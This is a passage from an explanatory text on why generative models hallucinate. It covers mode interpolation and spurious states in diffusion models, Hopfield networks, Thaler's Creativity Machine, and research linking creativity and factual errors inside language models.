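Locality is one explanation of extra fingers. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, offer another, based on how smoothly a network can change its output. They define the hallucinations of a model as the set

H = {x : q(x) < ε}

where q(x) is the probability density of x in the real data and ε is zero or vanishingly small. Every hallucination is then outside the source distribution by definition, as in Das and Srivastava's framework. The advantage here is that Aithal and colleagues designed some of the sources themselves, so they could check whether an output was outside.

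One training set consists of black-and-white pictures with three columns. Each column contains its own shape half of the time: a triangle on the left, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right. No picture has two of the same shape. A diffusion model trained on these pictures still drew two of the same shape in about 5% of its output.

To find the cause, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on single numbers drawn from three bell curves, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They counted a number, such as 1.5, as a hallucination if it was more than six standard deviations from every centre. A perfect model would produce a hallucination about once in 500 million draws. They drew 100 million numbers from the trained model and found values throughout the gaps between the curves, with fewer farther from the centres.

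Some numbers fell in the gaps because the network estimated the score function inaccurately. When almost no noise is left, a number just below 1.5 should move down towards 1, and one just above it should move up towards 2. The exact score climbs from about −160 to +160 over a distance of roughly 0.01, but the network learned a much gentler slope. Numbers near 1.5 therefore got too weak a push in either direction, and some were still there when the process ended. When Aithal and colleagues generated numbers with the exact score instead of the network's estimate, none fell in the gaps.

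They call this *mode interpolation*, a mode being a peak of the distribution. It happened only between nearest neighbours. When they moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer values fell between it and the peak at 2. With 25 peaks in a square grid, the false points lay between adjacent peaks, and when they rotated the grid by 45 degrees, the points lay along the rotated grid lines. The model also produced fewer false values when it had more training examples or used more steps. These outputs are outside the source distribution, more clearly so than an invented birthday or package name. But they lie between familiar examples, and they become rarer as the model's estimate of the source improves.

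For the pictures of shapes, the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation, not in the pixels. In that representation, pictures with the square near the top and pictures with the square near the bottom form separate clusters. Generated pictures with a square in both places lie between the two clusters.

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands from a collection covering 190 people. The model generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight, although it rarely made other obvious mistakes such as blurring. They treat this as mode interpolation in real data, but the step from shapes to hands is an analogy. A six-fingered hand cannot lie between two peaks in the number of fingers, because no photograph showed a hand with seven. It might lie between two poses in the model's internal representation, as the two squares do,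 but they did not show this.

### Detecting a wrong picture as it forms

At each step, the network's noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished picture. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this prediction usually settles down near the end for a valid picture, while for a hallucination it keeps changing. They therefore measured its variance over a range of late steps:

variance = average of (prediction at each step − mean prediction)²

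Discarding outputs with high variance removed over 95% of the hallucinations in the synthetic datasets while keeping 96% of the valid samples. In a test on about 130 generated pictures of hands, labelled by eye, the same method removed 80% of the wrong hands and kept 81% of the right ones. Since 40 of the labelled hands were wrong and 88 were right, filtering would cut the share of wrong hands from about 31% to about 10%.

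Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, detect hallucinations using a picture's *local intrinsic dimension*. This is the number of independent ways the picture can vary while still looking like something the model would produce. A hand can vary in pose, skin tone and lighting. Around a hallucinated hand, the model also allows variations that make no sense, such as a change in the number of fingers, so its dimension is higher. On 128 generated hands that people had labelled, this measure identified the wrong ones better than the variance method did.

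Sobieski and colleagues also altered the generation process to steer each picture towards a lower dimension. In their tests with human judges, this reduced hallucinations more than the alternatives did. The steering shifts the model's output towards pictures to which it already assigns high probability, and so changes the probabilities it learned. The likelihood ratio is below 1 for this shift, as it is for the finetuning that made invented package names rarer.

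In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built three datasets with fixed rules about how many objects a picture may contain, ranging from simple shapes to 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands. Raising the number of generation steps from 25 to 100 reduced counting errors on the synthetic datasets, but often did not for hands. Standard measures of image quality correlated only weakly with the rate of counting errors. A model can evidently match the overall look of its training pictures well while breaking a rule that holds in all of them.

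### What separates a new hand from a wrong one

A six-fingered hand shows that a model has gone beyond its corpus. Let D mean that the model does more than copy, and H that it draws a six-fingered hand. If every hand in the corpus has five fingers, a model that only copies never draws a sixth, so P(H | not D) is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. But a new hand with five fingers proves the same thing, so the extra finger adds no evidence beyond the fact that the picture is new.

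In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why image generators often draw readable letters but combine them into nonsense. They trained a UNet on pictures of 16 brackets in a row, in which the numbers of left and right brackets were always even. The training set contained 5% of the valid sequences. The model soon drew clear brackets, but only about half of its sequences obeyed the rule, the same share that random choice would produce.

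Locality explains this result. The model cannot follow the rule because it draws each bracket mainly from its own part of the picture. The other 15 brackets together determine each one, but any fewer give no information about it. At this rate of success, about 95% of the valid sequences it drew would have been new to the corpus, so it produced nearly as many new valid sequences as hallucinations. This corresponds to a γ of about one half in Uzunoglu and colleagues' formula.

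Lu and colleagues also trained models on images of four handwritten digits, in which the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two. They left 200 of the 670 valid combinations out of the training data. Early in training, most of the generated images broke the rule. Eventually, 20.6% of the images from a UNet followed it, as did about 90% of those from a transformer, which has attention throughout. But the models learned to follow the rule by copying combinations from the training data, and valid new combinations made up less than 0.5% of either model's output.

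To measure locality, Lu and colleagues calculated how much of the network's estimate for one digit depended on that digit's own quarter of the picture. The share stayed above 75% throughout training for the UNet, but for the transformer it began high and dropped just as the accuracy rose. Since a transformer can use the whole picture from the start, they conclude that the bias comes from training and not only from the architecture.

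These models could avoid hallucinating only by copying, which fits Parakhin's prediction that a model with fewer hallucinations will be duller. But the trade-off comes from the networks, not from novelty itself. A short program could produce all 670 combinations, and no false ones, by picking three digits at random, calculating the fourth and discarding impossible results.

The same mechanism produces both welcome new pictures and six-fingered hands, by combining familiar parts in ways that the training data does not contain. The six-fingered hand is an error because it breaks a rule about hands that people know and the mechanism does not enforce. People can also want combinations that are absent from the data. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that not all mode interpolation is hallucination, and cites work in which researchers deliberately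 guided a model to blend attributes in ways absent from its training data.

Being further from the training data doesn't make the pictures better either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a UNet on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and had each generate images from the same starting noise. They varied the number of *pooling layers*, which shrink the picture inside the network and so widen the area that influences each pixel.

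| Change to the network | Faces it generated |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training pictures |
| Three pooling layers (the usual setting) | New and fairly realistic |
| Two pooling layers | New but badly distorted |
| Three pooling layers with fewer channels | New but blurred |

All four networks were trained on the same data, and three generated images that were not in it. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases of its architecture fit the distribution it is meant to learn. They take this as evidence that neither locality alone nor the statistics of the data alone can explain originality. A model produces realistic new faces when the ways it departs from its training data happen to suit faces.

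### Training on generated pictures

Hallucinations can also make later models depart from the original data. As generated pictures spread online, they are likely to end up in those models' training data. Aithal and colleagues simulated an extreme case by training one model on real data, a second only on the first model's output, and so on.

In the experiment with the grid of 25 peaks, each model after the first trained on 100,000 points drawn from the previous model. These included false points between the peaks, which the new model learned as data and added to. By the twentieth generation, the 25 peaks had almost merged into one. In the experiment with shapes, the share of pictures with two of the same shape began at about 5% and reportedly grew exponentially.

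A simple calculation shows how errors can accumulate even without any acceleration. Suppose each model faithfully reproduces the false share of its corpus and turns another 5% of the valid remainder into new errors. After n generations, the false share is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% in the first generation, about 23% in the fifth and 64% in the twentieth. If a filter removes 95% of the false pictures and 5% of the valid ones before each round of training, the false share in the corpus stays at about 0.3%.

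Aithal and colleagues tested such a filter, using the variance of the predictions to choose which pictures to keep. For the grid and the shapes, it left far fewer hallucinations than discarding pictures at random. They ran the same comparison on handwritten digits, producing 65,000 pictures in each generation and keeping 60,000. Quality still declined over the generations, but more slowly with the variance filter than with random removal.

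In these experiments, falsehoods and distance from the original data increase together, as the departure reading predicts. But each model after the first stays close to its own training distribution, which already contains its predecessors' errors. For a third-generation model, a picture with two squares is an ordinary training example. The models drift from the original data because each one imitates its own training data, including the errors, and in the grid this reduced variety. The accumulated errors did not produce valuable new ideas in any of these experiments.

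### How far the result carries to text

One part of the argument applies to any generative model. A language model that fitted a finite corpus perfectly could only reproduce text from it, so everything new in its output depends on how it falls short of a perfect fit. The patch mechanism does not apply as broadly. Quanta Magazine notes that large language models also appear to be creative without relying on locality and equivariance, and Biroli calls the theory "a very important part of the story" but not the whole of it. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a review, finds that most research on how models move from copying to generalising concerns images and other continuous data, and that language is less explored.

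Text consists of separate symbols, or *tokens*, whereas a pixel can take a continuous range of values. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the theory to tokens. Their models add noise by replacing tokens at random, and the formula compares a noisy patch with every patch in the corpus. If d is the number of positions at which the two differ, the training patch gets a weight of

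e^(−β × d)

where β grows as the noise disappears. Near the end, only the closest training patches count. As in Kamb and Ganguli's theory, a model that could use the whole picture would copy, and a model limited to patches produces mosaics.

Bechara and colleagues tested this on small pictures, not text, and each token could take two, four or eight values. For photographs with eight values, the trained network and the formula agreed on the most probable token 92% of the time with patches three tokens wide, but only 82% of the time with patches seven wide. They explain that with larger patches and more values, the corpus misses more of the possible patches. A patch of three by three tokens with eight values has about 134 million possible forms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a sequence of only three tokens has 125 trillion, so a language model would soon be working far from any exact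 match in the corpus. Bechara and colleagues leave attention, which most language models depend on, to future work.

Diffusion models that write text provide more direct evidence. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) trained such models on increasingly large portions of a collection of English sentences. They replaced some tokens in a sentence at random and measured how many the model restored. With little training data, the models restored training sentences almost perfectly but failed on sentences outside the training data, often changing even the tokens that had not been replaced. With more training data, the models became worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until the two rates were the same. Larger models needed more data to reach this point.

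After the change, a damaged training sentence often came back as a different sentence that mixed original and new words. Image models make the same shift from copying to novelty, and the theory of associative memory offers an explanation that doesn't rely on patches. Pham and colleagues measured whether the models could restore sentences and how certain their token predictions were, but not whether the new sentences were true.

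The resemblance to ordinary language models is therefore suggestive at best. The false citation that Bown reports and the invented package "react-codeshift" both look like mosaics: their parts fit together locally, but the whole doesn't exist, which can only be confirmed by checking a library catalogue or a package registry. Kamb and Ganguli's formula can reproduce a particular image of three-legged trousers from its starting noise, but none of these theories can yet reproduce a particular false citation.

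## False memories in associative networks

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a neural network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Sometimes the network settles on a pattern that nobody stored. For decades, most researchers treated these false memories as defects. In the 1990s the inventor Stephen Thaler built a machine to use them. Researchers have recently found something similar in diffusion models, around the point where the models stop copying their training images.

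### Recall as a way downhill

A Hopfield network consists of units that are each set to +1 or −1. A pattern is one setting of all the units, such as a small picture in which +1 is a white pixel and −1 a black one. To store a set of patterns, one gives every pair of units a weight, which is the number of stored patterns in which the two units agree minus the number in which they differ. Any pattern x then has an *energy*,

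E(x) = −Σ W_ij × x_i × x_j

where W_ij is the weight between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The energy is low if the pairs in x agree and differ in the same way as in the stored patterns.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy, or *cue*, and updates one unit at a time. It multiplies the value of every other unit by that unit's weight to the one being updated, adds the results, and sets the updated unit to the sign of the total. Every change lowers the energy, so the process must stop at a *minimum*, a pattern where changing any single unit would not lower the energy further. When recall succeeds, the minimum is the stored pattern that the cue came from.

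A network with eight pixels and three stored patterns is small enough to check by hand:

| | Pixels 1 to 8 | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern A | + + + + − − − − | −20 |
| Stored pattern B | + + − − + + − − | −20 |
| Stored pattern C | + − + − + − + − | −20 |
| Cue | + + + + + − − − | −10 |
| False memory | + + + − + − − − | −12 |

The cue is pattern A with pixel 5 wrong. If the network updates pixel 5 first, the total is −5, so the pixel turns black again and the network has recovered A. If it updates pixel 4 first, the total is −1, so pixel 4 turns black and the network stops at the false memory in the last row. This pattern has a higher energy than A, but the network stays there because changing any one of the eight pixels would raise the energy further.

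Physicists call such a minimum a *spurious state*. This one is a blend of the stored patterns, in which each pixel has the value it has in most of them. It differs from each stored pattern in two pixels.

Bao Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, explains why researchers wanted to get rid of these states. The network was built for recall, and a spurious state is a failed recall. Spurious states also multiply as the network stores more patterns. With N units and random patterns, a Hopfield network can hold only about 0.14N patterns, or 140 for a network of 1,000 units. Beyond that, the patterns interfere so much that the network loses all of them at once. In 1983 Hopfield and colleagues proposed "unlearning", which raises the energy of the states that the network falls into by itself. Unlearning is slow and removes only some of the spurious states.

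A blend of random patterns is also worthless, because the patterns have no common structure for it to share. The thesis describes more recent work by Silvio Kalaj and colleagues, who overloaded networks with patterns that shared an underlying structure. New minima formed close to examples from the same source that the researchers had never stored, and the network could still recall the stored ones. The value of a false memory therefore depends partly on whether the source has a structure that the blend can preserve.

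### Thaler's noisy network and its critic

Thaler's Creativity Machine produces false memories on purpose. The patent document *Device for the Autonomous Generation of Useful Information* (1997), which goes back to a US filing of October 1994, describes its two neural networks. Engineers train the first on a field of knowledge and then disturb it by increasing amounts so that it outputs a stream of "concepts", which the second network monitors.

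Imagination Engines, Thaler's company, describes the effects of disturbing a trained network with small random changes to its connections. Below a critical level of disturbance, the network mostly reproduces what it learned. Just above that level, it mostly produces new patterns that are plausible for the field, and at high levels it produces nonsense. Thaler uses "confabulation" to mean a stable pattern that matches nothing the network learned.

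Weber's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* describes an experiment from Christmas Eve 1988, in which Thaler trained a network on Christmas carols, one character at a time, and then destroyed its neurons. Thaler expected jumbled letters, but the network produced the line "All men go to good earth in an eternal silent night". No carol contains this sentence, though it uses the vocabulary and grammar of carols. The invented citations and package names are also new combinations of familiar parts.

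The second network, or critic, selects which patterns to keep. According to Imagination Engines, it selects for novelty, usefulness or value, and its output can raise the noise to produce stranger ideas or lower it so that the first network can learn the good ones. Weber mentions only novelty, measured by distance from the training data. A critic that used distance alone would favor nonsense, so the quality of the selected patterns depends heavily on what else the critic has learned.

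This is an early and unusually explicit form of the departure reading. The noise changes the connections the network learned, which is plainly a model shift, and the shift produces both falsehood and novelty. But by the company's own description, only falsehood keeps rising with the noise. Plausible new patterns appear only in a band just above the critical level. The design also needs a separate network to find the good ones, just as later systems that generate proteins or proofs need a checker.

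The machine does little to explain why an undisturbed model hallucinates. It shows that a shift can produce false outputs, which is relevant to P(H | D). But language models invent package names even without noise, when they always choose the most probable next piece of text, so P(H | not D) is far from zero.

### What the machine has achieved

Thaler's claims go well beyond the patented design. Imagination Engines describes the Creativity Machine as "vastly more powerful" than genetic algorithms, which improve designs by random mutation and selection, and as an emulation of the brain circuit behind intelligence and consciousness. The company gives no measurements for either claim. It also dates Thaler's discovery to 1975, 13 years before the carols. In an article on the company's website, Thaler writes that, to his knowledge, nobody else had tried to get useful information out of noise in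 neural networks. The Boltzmann machine, a 1985 relative of the Hopfield network, already used random changes to generate new patterns from what it had learned, though its inventors did not present it as a machine for inventing things.

There is independent evidence for some of the machine's uses. Weber saw a contract showing that Gillette had used the machine when designing the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush, and reports that Thaler received $2 million in funding to develop target-seeking robots. The contract shows that Gillette paid for the machine, but not how much of the toothbrush came from it.

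Opinions of the machine vary with what people are judging. The computer scientist Robert Kozma considered the approach far more flexible than rule-based artificial intelligence, according to KDnuggets' *The Machine That Invents* (2004), a summary of a newspaper profile. The neuroscientist Christof Koch looked through Thaler's website for Weber and responded to claims about machine consciousness with "My BS detectors scream". Andreas Mershin, a physicist who works with Thaler on detecting cancer, told Weber that these claims distract from valuable technology. Weber writes that DABUS, Thaler's later and larger system, produces "a lot of drivel" on the way to useful ideas.

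In *the merry go round broke down* (2007), a blog post about music from the machine, the musician Soho the Dog raises an objection about the critic. The post argues that the machine tries permutations until it consistently gets the result it was set up to seek, which is "Thaler smiling". If so, the final selection reflects Thaler's taste, and the noise adds only variety.

None of these assessments is a controlled test. A useful test would measure how many patterns the noisy network produced, what share the critic kept, and what share independent judges found valuable. It would then run the same critic on patterns from a simpler source, such as random recombinations of the training examples. The Creativity Machine is an interesting design, but without such a comparison it provides weak evidence about where new ideas come from.

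### One formula for memory and for image generation

Recent work on spurious states rests on measurements. It begins with a similarity between two formulas. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced *dense associative memories*, which have a steeper energy function than the original Hopfield network and can therefore store many more patterns. In one common version, the energy is

E(x) = −(1/β) × ln Σ exp(−β × |x − ξ|²)

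where the sum runs over the stored patterns ξ, |x − ξ| is the distance between x and a stored pattern, and β controls how sharply the formula separates the patterns.

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, compare this with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. They consider a model that fits its training pictures perfectly, with noise of variance s² added to each picture. The probability of each noisy picture then corresponds to the energy

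E(x) = −2s² × ln Σ exp(−|x − ξ|²/(2s²))

where the ξ are now the training pictures. If β equals 1/(2s²), the two formulas are identical. Training a diffusion model therefore corresponds to storing memories, the amount of noise corresponds to the blurring between them, and generating a picture corresponds to recall. *In search of dispersed memories* had already interpreted diffusion models this way. Pham and colleagues asked whether diffusion models also have spurious states.

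With one training picture, the only minimum is that picture. With two, a new minimum can appear between them. Suppose the two "pictures" are the numbers −1 and 1. Setting the slope of the energy to zero gives

x = tanh(x/s²)

and the solutions that are minima depend on the noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise, s | Minima of the energy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.96 and 0.96 |
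| 0.9 | −0.70 and 0.70 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

As the noise grows, the two minima move towards each other and merge once the standard deviation reaches half the distance between the training examples. The single minimum at 0 matches neither example, so Pham and colleagues count it as a spurious state.

This does not yet explain a false memory in a finished picture. Generation ends with almost no noise, where the exact formula has its minima at the training pictures, so a perfect model would only copy them. The thesis notes that the theory assumes generation stops while a small amount of noise remains. It also notes that a real network has a limited size and that its output need not follow the slope of any energy function. Only experiments could show whether trained networks have spurious states.

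### Two, nine and a thousand points on a circle

In their simplest experiment, Pham and colleagues trained small diffusion models on points drawn at random from a circle of radius 1. The circle is the source distribution, and the energy is easy to plot because each example has only two coordinates.

With two training points, the model had its minima at those points and reproduced them. With nine, some minima appeared where there was no training point, and they had lower energy than the training points nearby. With 1,000, the minima had joined into a continuous valley along the circle, and all the generated points lay close to it. The exact formula gives the same valley for an unlimited number of training points. When little noise remains, the energy is approximately

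E = (R − 1)²

where R is the distance from the centre. The direction from the centre no longer matters, so every point on the circle is an equally good output, whether or not it was in the training data.

Geometry may explain why the amount of data matters so much. Suppose the training points are evenly spaced around the circle and a model averages two neighbours. With two points, the average is the centre of the circle, as far from the circle as a blend can be. With nine, it lies about 6% of the radius inside the circle, and with 1,000 only about 0.0005%. As the corpus grows, the same averaging goes from producing obvious errors to producing nearly perfect new examples.

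Pham and colleagues, however, define a spurious state by its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to it. They do not claim that these states are averages, and they leave open how a network constructs them.

### Sorting pictures by their duplicates

Nobody can plot an energy landscape over thousands of pixel values, so Pham and colleagues looked for spurious states indirectly. For each generated picture, they searched for the closest match among the training pictures and among the other generated pictures. Many starting points lead to the same minimum, so a model that has one should produce nearly the same picture repeatedly. In a flat valley, two runs almost never end at the same place.

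| Class | Near-duplicate in the training set | Near-duplicate among the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Usually |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

They applied the test to pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, small photographs of objects and animals, and photographs of churches. For each collection, they trained 38 models on sets ranging from two pictures to the whole collection, and had each model generate four times as many pictures as it had trained on.

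One spurious picture from the clothing models is a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set contains many shirts with two sleeves and many with none, but not this one. The model generated it repeatedly, so it was not an accident of the starting noise. The thesis suggests that Kamb and Ganguli's patch mechanism may explain how models build such pictures. A shirt with one sleeve could combine one side of an ordinary shirt with the other side of a sleeveless one.

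In all four collections, the smallest training sets led mainly to copies and the largest mainly to generalised pictures. Spurious pictures were most frequent in between, as copying gave way to generalising, but they were never very common. For the small photographs, they peaked at about 4% of the output, with 5,862 training pictures.

The peak's position also depends on the model's size. The peak came at 2,568 training pictures for a network with 8.9 million parameters, and at 5,862 for one with 35.7 million. A larger network can memorise more pictures before it starts to produce anything else, just as a Hopfield network with more units can store more patterns.

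Two further measurements support the division into three classes. The researchers first measured how much noise they could add to a generated picture before the model no longer restored it. Memorised pictures generally tolerated the most noise, spurious pictures less, and generalised pictures very little. The researchers also measured how steeply the energy rises around each picture. On several collections, it rose most steeply around memorised pictures and least steeply around generalised ones. For the small photographs, however, the three groups overlapped heavily throughout the change from copying to generalising, and became somewhat easier to tell apart only with large training sets.

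Two details in the thesis make the percentages less firm. The researchers chose the cut-offs for a "duplicate" by hand for each training set, looking at the distribution of distances and inspecting borderline pictures. And when they generated eight times as many pictures as there were in the training set, instead of four times as many, the spurious share at the peak rose from about 4% to about 6%. A picture is more likely to have a match in a larger collection, so the line between spurious and generalised depends partly on how many pictures are generated. In both cases, the spurious share still rose to a peak and then fell.

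Such a search would need too much computing power for Stable Diffusion, a large commercial-scale model, so the researchers picked a few examples by hand and measured the steepness around them. Pictures in the intermediate range resembled a training picture but had, for instance, a different rug or different curtains, and the model produced them repeatedly from different starting noise. Because the researchers selected only a few pictures, their results can show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

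### What a spurious picture is a sign of

These results are the best support so far for treating a false memory as an early sign of novelty. A model that only memorises produces no spurious pictures, so a spurious picture shows that the model is no longer only memorising. Spurious pictures also appear at a particular stage, just as the model becomes able to produce endless new examples. A six-fingered hand is less informative about the model's stage, because a model can produce one at any stage beyond copying.

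In this evidence, though, a spurious picture is false as a memory, because it matches nothing the model stored. The duplicate test does not check whether the picture shows its subject correctly. A correct shirt with two sleeves would count as spurious if the model kept producing it and the training set lacked it, while trousers with three legs would count as generalised if they appeared only once. The same mismatch occurs in text. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai, which would count as generalised outputs by this test. An invented package name that returns in all ten runs is more like a spurious state, although the comparison is loose because a prompt already narrows what a language model will write.

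The effect also depends on the amount of training data, in a way that the departure reading does not predict. As the training set grows, the model moves away from its corpus by becoming a better estimate of the source distribution. On the circle, the model trained on nine points had begun to leave its examples, and the one trained on 1,000 had learned the circle itself. Spurious states appear at a stage between reproducing the corpus and learning the source distribution. If they were a sign of leaving the source, they should become more common as the model became more original, but they become rarer once it generalises fully. Generalised pictures are a separate class, with no near-duplicates and almost no basin of attraction.

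Pham's thesis offers a practical use for spurious pictures. Because they are common near the boundary with memorising, developers could treat a rise in their number as a warning that a model is close to copying its training data, and then stop training or add more examples. Such a picture can warn of copying when a model has been trained for too long, but it can also be a first sign of novelty when the training set is growing.

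The thesis also says that its results do not prove that spurious states cause generalisation. Increasing the amount of training data could produce both, first by crowding the memories until they merge and then by covering the source distribution more fully. In *Retrieval Dwelling*, Sinha and Kumar try to use the spurious stage by making a diffusion model spend longer in it while generating a picture. They interpret spurious states as flat regions where stored patterns can blend, whereas Pham and colleagues did not assume blending and generally found steeper surroundings for spurious pictures than for generalised ones. Changing how a trained model generates pictures also cannot show how it learned to generalise. To test whether spurious states cause generalisation, researchers would have to keep them from forming during training and see whether the model still learned to produce new pictures.

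## Story writing and trivia answers in the same model

In image generators, the same mechanism produces both new pictures and wrong ones. Language models are harder to study because nobody has a formula that predicts their output word by word, but researchers can alter parts of a trained model and see which abilities change. The view that hallucinations show a model leaving its training distribution predicts that falsehoods and valuable new ideas rise and fall together. There would be a mechanism for this if the parts of a model that make its stories original also make it answer trivia questions wrongly.

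*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports such a link in two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Replacing one component at a time

Both models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP block*, which processes the numbers for that token. Each head and MLP block adds its output to the stream, and the model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the final total.

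Because the contributions add up, researchers can remove one and leave the others in place, which is called *ablation*. Setting a contribution to zero is crude because the later layers work with its usual level. Glazer and colleagues therefore used *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. Suppose a component adds 5 to one number in the stream when the text concerns cars and 1 otherwise, with an average of 2. After mean ablation it always adds 2, so the later layers still receive a normal amount, but that amount carries no information about the text.

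The researchers treated each attention head as one component and divided each MLP block into quarters, because ablating a whole block damaged the model's text. They ablated the components one at a time and had the model write stories for two tests. In the first, the prompt gives three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and asks for a story of up to five sentences that is not about filling up a vehicle. The score, called *surprise*, rises with the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences. In the second, CS4, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. The researchers ranked the components by how much ablating them lowered each score, averaged the two rankings, and kept the top ten for each model.

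They then ablated these ten, again one at a time, while the model answered 2,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 real search-engine queries from Natural Questions. The model had to reply with a single word or phrase, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched an accepted answer. Ablating some of the ten raised accuracy on both collections by far more than ablating 200 components picked at random. The length of the answers barely changed, and the prediction of ordinary text did not become noticeably worse.

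Removing part of a network usually makes it worse at a task, so a gain in accuracy is striking. But not all of the top ten components produced a gain when removed. Glazer and colleagues present only the components whose gains exceeded the random range, and they give examples of corrected answers for four components in Llama and five in Qwen. Other components also mattered for stories, but removing them brought no comparable gain in accuracy.

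The random components are also a weak control, because most components of a large network have little effect when removed alone, whereas the researchers chose the top ten for their large effect on what the model writes. A stricter control would use components with an equally large effect on some other quality of the text, such as formality.

### Pushing the model in one direction

The second method, *steering*, adds something to the residual stream instead of replacing part of it. For 50 sets of three words, Glazer and colleagues had each model write one story from the creative prompt and one from a plain prompt that asked only for a coherent story. They averaged the residual stream over each story at a middle layer and took the difference:

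v = average for creative stories − average for plain stories

While the model writes, the software adds α × v to the stream at every token. A positive α pushes the model's activity towards that of the creative stories, and a negative α pushes it away. In one of the two models, this had the following effect on TriviaQA answers and on stories:

| α | Correct answers | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
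| −1 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +1.5 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

In the other model, accuracy fell from 54.2% at an α of −2 to 50.2% without steering and 44.0% at +2, while surprise rose from 0.039 to 0.051 and then 0.057.

Over the whole range, accuracy falls as surprise rises, but at intermediate settings one can change without the other. At α values of +1 and +1.5, the model in the table lost about seven points of accuracy, although its stories were no more surprising than before. In the other model, an α of −1.5 cut surprise by almost 30% and did not change accuracy.

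Steering is a model shift whose size and direction the researchers control. The unsteered model in the table got 55% of its answers wrong, compared with 66.2% at +2 and 50% at −2. Relative to the unsteered model, the likelihood ratios for a wrong answer are therefore about 1.2 at +2 and 0.9 at −2. A wrong answer is slight evidence for steering towards creative stories and against steering the other way.

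Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination direction from the difference between a model's activity on wrong and right answers to 500 trivia questions. They compared it with the creativity direction by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. As a control, they built a sentiment direction from positive and negative film reviews.

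| Directions compared | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity and hallucination | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Creativity and sentiment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Hallucination and sentiment | −0.39 | −0.13 |

The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A value of −0.46 is therefore surprisingly large for a property chosen because it was unrelated. In Qwen, both directions seem to contain something connected with sentiment. This does not account for their similarity, though. If one removes the sentiment direction from both, the cosine of what remains is

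(0.74 − 0.46 × 0.39) / (√(1 − 0.46²) × √(1 − 0.39²)) ≈ 0.69

The alignment is real, but a single control cannot rule out every other property that creative stories and wrong answers might have in common.

The directions also affected tasks other than stories. Steering Llama towards creativity raised its score for thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects from 19.3 to 28.6, and steering it away from factual accuracy raised the score to 22.4. Neither change improved its score for listing words as unrelated to each other as possible.

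### What kind of errors these were

The answers that ablation corrected are not very exotic:

| Question | Original answer | Answer after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Which country hosted the 2006 football World Cup? | Italy | Germany |
| Which nervous disorder makes a person suddenly fall asleep? | Cataplexy | Narcolepsy |
| Whom did Ralph Fiennes play in *Schindler's List*? | Oskar Schindler | Amon Göth |
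| In fashion, what are hobble, pencil and dirndl types of? | Clothing | Skirt |
| In which decade was the New Model Army created? | 1645 | 1640s |

Italy won the 2006 World Cup, and cataplexy is a sudden loss of muscle control that often accompanies narcolepsy. Each of the first three answers replaces the correct fact with something that often appears near it in text, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku credited a researcher it had some data on with a famous paper that other people wrote. Missing data cannot be the cause, because the model gave the right answer as soon as one component was set to its average value.

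The last two original answers are not false, since a hobble skirt is an item of clothing and 1645 is in the 1640s. They counted as hallucinations because they did not match the accepted answers, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from answering in the expected form. This small selection of examples cannot show how large that part is.

### Avoiding the obvious

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is structural, and that reducing hallucinations by targeting these components or directions will reduce creativity at least somewhat. But a simpler explanation fits the same results. Some components may lower the probability of the most expected continuation. In a story, this makes the next sentence more surprising, which is what the creative prompt requires by ruling out the obvious plot. In a quiz, the obvious answer is usually right, so the same tendency causes errors.

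Suppose that without such a component, a model would give "Germany" a probability of 50%, "Italy" 40% and all other answers combined 10%. The component multiplies the leading answer's probability by 0.7. After rescaling to total 100%, "Germany" has 41%, "Italy" 47% and the rest 12%. In these tests the model always gave its most probable answer, so it now answers "Italy". A higher temperature could not cause this switch, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

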